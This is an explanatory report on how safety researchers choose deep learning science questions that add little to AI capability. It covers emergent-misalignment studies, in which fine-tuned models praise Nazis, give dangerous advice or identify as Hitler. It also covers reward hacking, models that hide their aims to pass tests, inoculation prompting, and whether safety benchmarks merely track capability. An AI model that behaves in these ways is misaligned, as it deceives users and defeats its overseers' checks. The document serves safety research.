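# Rules for choosing less dual-use questions in deep learning science

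## What makes a question in deep learning science dual-use?

Deep learning science is the study of how neural networks learn, what they learn and why they generalise, or perform well on data outside their training set. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic search finds using examples. This search produces today's language models, yet nobody can fully explain why it works or what the resulting weights compute. Some AI safety researchers want that explanation for their work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because they doubt that anyone can align a system nobody understands. The explanation may also help a company build a stronger system, or the same system for less money. A finding that serves both purposes is dual-use, and a gain in general AI capability that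 safety research causes as a side effect is a capabilities externality. Safety researchers have suggested several rules of thumb for keeping that side effect small, most of them about which questions to study.

Deep learning science has no canonical boundaries, according to *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, and academics do most of the work in it. An informal blog post, *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), reduces the field to two questions, why networks can be trained at all and why they generalise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proper theory of the subject is now emerging. In *Learning mechanics*, an interview with the AI company Imbue, Jamie Simon calls that theory "learning mechanics" and contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability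 explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and its practitioners often compare it to biology. Safety researchers use "deep learning science" broadly, to include both.

### The agenda and its vocabulary

Loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Adam is a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour during training.

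Scaling laws are empirical patterns in how loss falls as developers add weights, data or computation. The points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from a few small ones, although there is no settled explanation for this pattern. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right after perhaps 100,000 further passes through the data. Researchers had seen grokking mostly in small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic when Marius Hobbhahn listed it among his open problems in *Marius' alignment agenda*, a long working document from 2022.

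Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, published a summary of that document in October 2022. In the summary, Hobbhahn (2022), in *Science of Deep Learning*, defines the subject roughly as "understanding DL systems and how they learn concepts". He proposes to pick a phenomenon such as grokking, find the conditions under which it arises, look inside the network for the mechanism, and then state a hypothesis precise enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it. Progress would show up as successful prediction. Could a researcher tell, from a network's size, data, compute and training settings alone, whether it will learn a given property before anyone trains it? (Hobbhahn has since moved to a more specific agenda at Apollo, a safety organisation, and warns readers of the longer document not to assume that he still stands behind all of it.)

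In December 2022 Hobbhahn returned to the subject. He argued that a safety agenda should study how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's circuits, the groups of connected components that together carry out some computation. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Hobbhahn wanted to know whether the circuits come to reflect the goal developers have in mind or only crude proxies for it. He left the question of how the optimizers Adam and SGD differ to others, because he thought it related only vaguely to alignment and plenty of people were already studying it.

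Hobbhahn makes that division without regard to danger, so a question can belong to a safety agenda and still be dual-use. He excludes the optimiser question because it is irrelevant and crowded, and the RLHF question, which he includes, is of commercial interest. He notes in his working document that feedback on about 50,000 to 100,000 prompts was enough for a language model with 1.3 billion weights to beat a 175-billion-weight model without such training. He then asks how the gain grows with the number of prompts. A safety researcher wants the answer to learn how deep the change goes, but a company could use it to decide how much feedback to buy. Hobbhahn says in a footnote that he counts RLHF as capabilities work.

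His test of prediction has the same property. A method that could forecast from the training set-up whether a model will become deceptive could probably be adapted to forecast whether it will become good at programming, and a developer could use that second forecast to skip training runs that would give poor results. A more general reason to expect this overlap comes from Jesse Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, named after a mathematical theory that relates training data to the structures that form inside a model. He argues that training data controls both a model's capabilities and its values, and that every alignment technique in practical use looks like an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. If he is right, a good theory of how data shapes a network would necessarily explain both capabilities and values.

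### Three routes from understanding to capability

Research on an overlapping subject speeds up progress only if somebody uses its findings to build a better system. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) describes three ways this could happen. It focuses on interpretability, but Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions it includes, remarked that worries about basic insights apply to the science of machine learning more widely.

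The first route is direct insight, in which a researcher changes a network to understand it and finds that the changed network also performs better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also improved performance, though one had made them more interpretable with almost no loss of performance. The second route is motivation, in which a published finding gives someone else the idea for a capability improvement. For instance, two capability papers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) as a core motivation. The last route is support. For example, a tool that reliably detects whether a network has learned a concept lets an engineer check each attempt at fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) without waiting for slower tests, and so make more attempts in the same time.

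Some of these routes are easier for the original researcher to notice than others. A direct gain shows up in the researcher's own benchmark scores. An idea that the work gives a reader appears in the reader's paper, if the reader publishes one, and a tool's contribution to a product may never become public. Checking only whether an experiment improved the model therefore covers just one of the three routes.

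### The first objection

A commenter on Hobbhahn's October post made an early and fairly blunt case against the agenda, ranking deep learning science among the least useful areas for someone interested in alignment. The commenter argued that the problem was neither neglected nor obviously tractable, because several academic subfields had been trying to explain why machine learning works and had not settled the matter. Since everyone wants to know the answer, including people who want stronger AI, the commenter also found it "very unclear" how an insight into why SGD works could fail to be a capabilities contribution. Another commenter replied that this understanding was highly neglected precisely because SGD works so well without it. The sceptic then gave an example in which a researcher studying training dynamics discovers that only certain parts of some model component matter for performance.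 The researcher removes the other parts and uses the freed resources to scale up, which improves the model. The insight leads directly to a stronger model, even though the researcher means no harm and no second team is involved.

The commenter concluded that advocates of the work need to argue that its alignment gains are larger, and that this is harder to argue than it is for interpretability. They did not claim that the work does net harm.

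In the post itself, Hobbhahn conceded that better understanding of a technology can always make it more efficient or powerful, and that some of the research could increase capabilities more than alignment. But he argued that understanding tends to favour alignment, because alignment needs it more. Developers can improve a model by trial and error, keeping whatever raises the score. This works much less well when the problem is that a model conceals its aims, since a model that conceals them well will pass the test. He called this a "defender's advantage". In the comments, someone gave the sceptic a more guarded reply, granting that some of the work could be capabilities work and calling for caution, but maintaining that important questions about what networks learn require a better understanding of the whole training pipeline.

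The historical record gives this reply some support. Hobbhahn and Chan note that most advances in capability came from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and that detailed understanding of networks contributed little. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who works on that theory, said that capabilities progress had so far required essentially no theory, whereas alignment might turn out to be blocked without it. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, reports that the people who build AI systems are pessimistic about deep learning theory, which suggests that they are not waiting for it. But it also says that all but three or four groups of independent safety researchers have given up on the theory, and a theory too weak to help developers may also be too weak to help anyone align a model.

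A larger weakness of the reply is that "understanding favours alignment" is a claim about the average project. It could be true of the field but false of the sceptic's researcher with the redundant component, and a person choosing what to work on next year has to judge the particular project.

### The trade-off as a formula

Murfet said that he and his colleagues try to judge the ratio of a project's contribution to alignment to its contribution to capabilities, and admitted that he had no very systematic way of doing it. What a systematic way would have to compute is simple enough to write down. A project is worth doing if

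*a* > *k* × *c*

where *a* is the alignment progress it produces, in weeks; *c* is the number of weeks by which it speeds up AI capabilities; and *k* is the harm of one week of acceleration, measured in weeks of alignment progress. The inequality puts into symbols a comparison from the post *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks*, whose author takes time as the common unit and would weigh a project's effect on the time to alignment against its effect on the time to doom. The same author complains that hardly anybody attempts the estimate, even in private, and that in practice people "just look at vibes".

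If a week of acceleration took one ordinary week of work from the alignment field and did no other harm, *k* would be 1. It could well be higher, because the lost week comes off the end of the available time, when the field may be larger and the models it studies may be closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments lose the week too.

For example, suppose a study of training dynamics would yield three weeks of alignment progress, so *a* = 3, and *k* = 4. If the study speeds up capabilities by half a week, the harm is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is less than 3, so the study passes. If it speeds them up by a whole week, the harm is 4 and the study fails. The threshold is *c* = 0.75 weeks, a little over five days.

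Nobody can measure *c* directly, let alone to within five days, because it is a counterfactual effect, the difference between the world with the study and the world without it, and we can observe only one of those worlds. If another group would have published the same result a month later, the study's contribution is whatever developers gained by having it a month early. Rare large effects make *c* even harder to judge. Suppose a finding has a 95 per cent chance of accelerating nothing and a 5 per cent chance of accelerating AI by 20 weeks. Its expected *c* is one week, so it fails with the figures above, but 19 times out of 20 the researcher would see no harm and might conclude that the choice had been fine. Hobbhahn and Chan think the real distribution is skewed in this way.

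The value of *c* also depends on how AI develops. Murfet described two cases. If present methods lead to dangerous capability without any deep new insight, extra theory hardly changes when that happens, and *c* is close to zero for nearly all his work. If progress stalls on a problem that only better theory can solve, a theory of how learning machines work might let developers design a solution, and he would want to reconsider. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same paper in the two cases. Estimates of *a* and *k* are rough too, but a researcher at least sets out to produce *a* and can say what it would consist of.

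### Four substitutes for the estimate

Rules of thumb are a way of deciding without a figure for *c*. Four of them bear on deep learning science:

1. Study alignment-specific phenomena, meaning behaviours or mechanisms that bear on what a model aims at or conceals, such as deception, rather than loss.
2. Ask whether an AI company would pay for the result, and treat a yes as a warning.
3. Prefer analysing trained models to improving training.
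4. Delay or withhold efficiency findings, meaning results that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, data or time.

Each rule replaces the unmeasurable quantity with something a researcher can check from a desk. The rules come from different people, some of whom argued only for something similar. The post on misuse risks argues that researchers who don't track whether their work will reach a specific and necessary alignment milestone end up doing capabilities work by default, which is an early form of the rule about alignment-specific phenomena. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan printed, thinks it worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. This is close to the question about what a company would pay for, though Nanda's version allows a result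 that does both. Hobbhahn and Chan grade projects by risk. They put foundational insights at the top, because these can change architectures or training regimes, and the discovery of one more circuit in an existing model near the bottom. They also recommend differential publishing, which means sharing work with high capabilities potential with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

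The rule about withholding governs what to do with an answer, while the other rules govern which question to ask. Researchers disagree about which decision deserves more attention. Nanda and Casper emphasize the choice of question. Nanda thinks most work that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing, and Casper says it may often be better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda relies more on withholding. He expected to keep at least some of the work private by default, and treated the option of not publishing as a reason to pursue questions whose answers might prove awkward.

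A researcher with a result knows far more about its likely uses than one with a proposal, which is a reason to wait for results before judging a question's risk. But by then the researcher has put months into the work, colleagues have probably heard about it, and a career may depend on the paper. Publication also can't be undone. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a 2023 post, adds that the balance of risk and reward varies between projects and shifts as capabilities and safety evolve, so a question that looked harmless when the work began may turn out to have a harmful answer.

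## Does it help to study alignment-specific phenomena rather than loss?

A language model's loss falls whenever the model gets better at anything that helps it predict text, such as grammar or arithmetic, so an explanation of how loss falls is useful to anyone who trains models. Knowing why a model deceives people seems more useful to those who want to stop the deception. The rule that researchers should study alignment-specific phenomena is based on the assumption that the subject of research largely determines who will use the results.

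### The argument for studying models' values

A commenter gave a detailed argument for the rule in a forum discussion of H3, a language-model design whose creators drew on interpretability research. The commenter argued that a general insight into neural networks can serve alignment or capabilities, but improving capabilities is easier and many more people are trying to do it, so capability researchers will find most of the uses. The commenter thought this would be true even of an insight that would help alignment more if the two fields were equally large and their problems equally hard.

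Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 capability researchers each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a use for a general insight, while 50 alignment researchers each have a 0.5 per cent chance. On average, the insight leads to ten capability uses and a quarter of an alignment use. Now suppose that a narrower study, of how models come to hold particular values, gives each capability researcher a 0.01 per cent chance and each alignment researcher a 2 per cent chance. On average, the study leads to 0.1 capability uses and one alignment use, even though there are still 1,000 capability researchers.

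The commenter had two real cases in mind. Anthropic studied circuits in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to understand the architecture and its training in general. All the capability papers that used interpretability seemed to the commenter to rely on this research. A team working on shard theory, an account of how values form in trained systems, studied only values. Its work led to activation additions, in which a researcher adds chosen numbers to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to steer its behaviour. The commenter knew of no other new alignment method that had come out of interpretability, but admitted that two cases were little evidence.

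The commenter therefore advised studying the values of models, or at least parts of them that bear directly on alignment. The work could still be ambitious and theoretical. It didn't have to produce a ready-made fix, as long as the researcher could predict that any eventual use would be for alignment. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which is called superposition. The commenter expected that solving superposition would do net harm, even though it would also help alignment in the short term.

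A critic in the same discussion thought the comparison unfair because much exploratory interpretability aims to understand networks thoroughly and isn't yet trying to fix a particular problem, so the number of fixes it has produced is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. The critic also disputed the count, saying that a steering method very similar to activation additions had apparently grown out of interpretability work on a network that plays the board game Othello. The commenter replied that the future alignment benefits might well be real, but that large capability gains would arrive before and alongside them.

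Another participant questioned whether capabilities benefit more just because they are easier to improve. They may be easier to improve because there are already many ways to do it, in which case one more way adds little. Alignment may be so hard that a single workable approach would be very valuable. In the invented example, the ten capability uses would hardly matter if developers could have made the same gains in other ways. This is a good objection, because the harm from these uses depends on what they add beyond what developers could have done anyway, and counting them doesn't measure that.

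The same participant pointed out that targeted work solves the problems it targets faster, but that ambitious work is more likely to help with problems nobody knew to target. The commenter had already suggested, in reply to the critic, that researchers could test whole classes of problem directly and report only the findings that bear on them. But researchers would have to think of those classes first, and a list of alignment problems drawn up in advance would probably not have included the possibility that training a model on insecure code could change what it says about the Nazis.

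### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design. Each training example paired a programming request with an answer that contained insecure code. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the answer did not warn about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell to 47.4 per cent.

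Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. They therefore suspected that the misalignment came from the malicious intent implied by giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

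To decide which answers count as misaligned, researchers usually have another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the common rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also uses, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish, which might also get a low alignment score.

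Turner, Soligo and colleagues followed up this discovery by studying how misalignment develops during fine-tuning, and reported abrupt transitions. Researchers who study abrupt drops in loss ask the same kind of question, about what changed inside the network at that moment and what triggered it. Knowing what triggers a drop in loss might let developers trigger it earlier and save computation. Triggering misalignment earlier would have no commercial benefit, but knowing what triggers it might help developers stop the fine-tuning in time or watch for warning signs.

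So far the rule seems to work, but the contrast between studying alignment-specific phenomena and studying loss gets weaker once researchers start to explain the phenomena. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on narrow datasets such as insecure code and risky financial advice, then compared each model's training loss with the harmlessness of its answers on other subjects. In most cases misalignment rose as training loss fell, along a roughly logarithmic curve. Misalignment can still change abruptly over time, since in some runs the loss itself fell quickly and then levelled off. A researcher who wants to know how far misalignment will spread therefore also has to study loss, at least on the narrow task.

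Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning schedule, which sets how big a step training takes at each stage, to look for a run that had both lower training loss and better-aligned answers than another. The largest gaps they found were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that the gaps were mostly noise. Although the experiment was about alignment, success would have given developers a way to teach a model a narrow task with fewer side effects, which many people who fine-tune models for ordinary commercial reasons would want.

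They had more success with prediction. From a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning, they could partly predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. This is close to the forecasting Hobbhahn hoped for, and it is dual-use for the same reason, since a developer could try to predict mathematics scores with the same method.

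A fundamental question about emergent misalignment is why the bad behaviour spreads. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models reach a broadly misaligned solution much more easily than one confined to the training task. Explaining why training favours the broad solution might show how to keep bad behaviour from spreading. It might also help a developer who trains a model on one kind of programming problem to spread the skill to others. The phenomenon is specific to alignment, but its explanation may be a general theory of how networks generalise, which the rule was meant to help researchers avoid.

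There may also be less to explain than it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. A handful of well-behaved examples seemed at first to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. An abrupt change in a model's answers may therefore be partly due to the dataset or the test, and a theory built on it could be of little use to anyone.

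### From finding to training technique

If studying models' values mainly leads to alignment uses, we should see this in what people have built from the findings. Two techniques are developed enough to examine. Both can reduce unwanted changes in a model's character during fine-tuning, and they work in similar ways.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers find one. They start from a plain-language description of the trait and collect the model's activations for two contrasting groups of responses. They average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other. They do this at several layers and keep the vector from the layer where it steers behaviour most strongly. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Adding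 it during fine-tuning can help prevent the model from learning the trait. If the training data would normally push the model towards malice, for example, the added vector already supplies that shift, so training changes the weights less in that direction. Developers then remove the vector, which should leave a model that has learned the task but not the malice.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that the vectors are better suited to measuring which traits training has cultivated in a model than to turning those traits up or down. It leaves open whether the measurements still hold after further fine-tuning. The traits it examines include agentic ones, which concern how a model acts on its own, and ones that experts consider desirable in a clinician. The method needs only a description of a trait, so it isn't limited to traits like malice or deceit, and a company could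 use it to look for the qualities it wants in a medical assistant. It's unclear how far this would improve general capability, though a vector for bedside manner probably wouldn't improve a model's reasoning much.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out at test time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added line "You always speak in Spanish". Without that line, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

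They then tried it on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and harmless-looking unpopular tastes in art and music. The single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced broad misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code went on writing it.

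Tan and colleagues tested the general capability of the insecure-code models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The inoculated models did not differ significantly from models that had the same fine-tuning without the instruction, and both groups had lost some accuracy compared with the original model. On this evidence, the technique improved alignment and had little effect on general capability, which is consistent with the rule.

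Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found more mixed effects on capabilities. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the inoculated model wrote more correct programs than it had before this training. The researchers think it learned proper syntax and the habit of following instructions from these solutions without learning to cheat. Another model, Mixtral, improved slightly with every instruction. In other experiments, most of the instructions that reduced flattery slightly lowered accuracy on the arithmetic task the model had trained on but raised it on a different one. Inoculating a model that was learning from clean Reddit data made it worse at following instructions.

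These gains are narrow, since a small model's progress on beginners' Python problems is not a major advance in AI. The more important capability effect may be that developers can get good results from flawed data without paying to clean it, which such scores don't measure. Wichers and colleagues motivate the technique by noting that better oversight of training can be expensive or infeasible. In one experiment, they trained a model to judge restaurant reviews using data with a misleading pattern, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to that pattern. In this report's terms, that is an efficiency finding, although it came from research into why models misbehave.

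According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check. The company's researchers found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. The commenter hoped for this kind of use, and a leading company adopted the technique quickly. It also lets the company continue training that might otherwise have produced a misaligned model, so some of the benefit goes to capabilities.

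The alignment benefit is smaller than the first results suggested. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that can lead it to identify as Hitler when a question uses a particular format. The model did so in 31 per cent of its answers without inoculation, while most of the inoculated models did so in at most 1 per cent. When the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the figure rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning, which told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, triggered the behaviour in many cases.

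In Anthropic's method, unlike in this experiment, the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated learning from its own answers in a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the original instruction, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had learned from another model's answers. Adding written reasoning to the training data also helped but did not remove the problem.

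### Recording safety and capability separately

All this makes it risky to classify research by its subject alone. In an online exchange about whether alignment and capabilities can be separated in deep learning, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety agreed that conceptual analysis can't easily separate them, but said that measurement can. He proposed that researchers record both general capability metrics, such as accuracy on a range of tasks, and safety metrics, such as how well a method detects trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model). They can then see whether an intervention improves the safety metrics, the capability metrics or both. He thought that without these measurements, researchers get away with asking others to trust their intuitions.

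Tan and colleagues did more or less what he asks, and their results depend on the comparison. Their inoculated models had lost some capability relative to the original model, but nothing significant relative to models that had the same fine-tuning without the instruction. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the technique, because the first also includes the effect of training on insecure code.

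The safety metric can also mislead. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like computer code, it gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. A researcher who recorded only the standard questions would have greatly overestimated how much the ordinary conversation improved safety.

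The usual tests for emergent misalignment can also fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A model might give dangerous medical advice because fine-tuning has made it malicious, or because fine-tuning has damaged its knowledge of medicine. The coherence threshold doesn't separate these cases, since wrong advice can be coherent. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in their specific behaviours. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from a public forum also made models more misaligned, though less so than fine-tuning on the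 most unpopular answers. Perhaps any narrow fine-tuning weakens some of a model's earlier safety training, whatever values the data imply.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Hendrycks's method needs safety metrics that measure something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which was Hendrycks's idea, tested whether common safety metrics do. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. If a benchmark score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can claim progress on safety by training a larger model.

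Their method has three steps. First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on about a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would dominate because of its units.

The next step reduces each model's scores to one number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most, the first principal component. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that benchmark, then

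capability score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ_b_*w*_b_

where *b* is the number of benchmarks. For the chat models this one number captured 70.8 per cent of all the variation in the scores. Models that are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others, so a single score loses less than one might expect. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model, among the examples the researchers list.

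Finally they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after turning the safety scores round where necessary so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

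where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Five hypothetical models, A to E, have capability ranks from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). On one safety benchmark, their ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The differences from the capability ranks are 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, so this benchmark mostly reproduces the capability ranking. On another benchmark, the ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26. The correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, so stronger models tend to do slightly worse on this benchmark.

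Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues analysed 26 chat models and found broadly similar results in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not been further trained to act as chat assistants.

They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

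| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer in conversation | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
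| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The results were similar when they used training compute as the measure of capability, with a correlation of 0.798 for MT-Bench. A benchmark with a strongly negative correlation can't easily be used to pass off capability as safety, but it is still related to capability. For example, the biosecurity scores follow the capability ranking as closely as the QuALITY scores do, but in the opposite direction.

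MT-Bench shows a problem with choosing research by its subject. Ren and colleagues classify it as an alignment benchmark because it measures how well a model gives people what they want, but people want competent answers, so it rewards capability. RLHF has the same problem. The researchers list several arguments for treating alignment as distinct, including that capability is what a system can do while alignment is how readily one can direct it. They think these distinctions make no difference for current alignment benchmarks, and conclude that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures.

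Their figures do suggest a better version of the rule. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, and strong models know more. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and strong models did no better on these and often did worse. A researcher could therefore study a model's propensities rather than its knowledge of values. The rate of emergent misalignment on open-ended questions measures propensity. TruthfulQA seems closer to measuring knowledge, so the drop in truthfulness that Betley and colleagues found is weaker evidence of bad intentions than the praise for Nazis. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction themselves, but insist that nobody should rely on it without calculating the correlation.

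The correlations can also change. The chat models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI, a test built from examples that had fooled earlier models, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.815. They recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, and that developers recheck it as training methods change.

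Even an up-to-date correlation only compares existing models on an existing benchmark. It doesn't measure what developers could do with a research finding. If emergent misalignment were uncorrelated with capability across 50 models, an explanation of why misalignment spreads from code to conversation could still teach a developer how to make useful skills spread. Hendrycks's before-and-after comparison is more informative because it tests an intervention, but it measures only the direct gain in the models the researcher tried. It would have missed the capability papers that Anthropic's work on induction heads later inspired.

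## What does it show if an AI company would pay for the result?

Researchers choosing a project can imagine offering the likely result to an AI company and ask whether the company would pay for it. They need only a description of the result to do this, whereas they can't compare a model's scores before and after an intervention until they have one to test. AI companies want models that are more capable and cheaper to run, and their engineers are good at spotting what helps, so a result they would pay for may well speed up AI. The test also covers benefits that a researcher's own benchmarks wouldn't measure, such as a tool that saves engineers time.

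### The nearest published versions

Nobody seems to have published the test in quite this form. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions Dane Sherburn used to choose between projects as a trainee alignment researcher. One question is whether the project has capabilities externalities, but the list gives no method for answering it.

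Neel Nanda asks a better question, which is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* he says he worries about direct effects on capabilities, but thinks trying to track indirect ones, such as a fundamental insight that someone else later builds on, is too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile.

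The two tests give different results for research on superposition, the overlapping of concepts inside a network. Hobbhahn and Chan speculate that a breakthrough in understanding it could make language models much easier to interpret and also cut their computing costs roughly tenfold. The pay test flags the project because a company would pay a great deal for that result. Nanda's question doesn't flag it, because the result would add to our understanding of models, and he considers the work well worth its side effects on capabilities. His question mainly flags work with no scientific interest, such as a trick that raises scores for reasons nobody investigates.

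A longer set of questions comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, who wrote a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. In shortened form, the questions are:

1. How is the work meant to reduce existential risks from advanced AI?
2. Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failures does it affect directly?
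3. Which contributing factors, such as safety culture, does it affect indirectly?
4. In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or otherwise be highly beneficial?
5. Do the findings depend on strong theoretical assumptions, easy tasks, weak models or delicate settings?
6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than people?
7. Does the approach depend on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability?
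8. Does it trade off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic utility?
9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities?
10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?
11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning?
13. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
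14. Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities or the study of AI?
15. What else about the work needs clarifying?

Questions 5 to 8 and 11 to 14 are tick boxes, and a tick generally counts against the work, though Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. Deep learning science would get several ticks. The full version of question 12 mentions scalability and optimisation, so a study of how optimisers work would get a tick there. Every project in the field would get one for question 14, because it advances the study of AI by definition.

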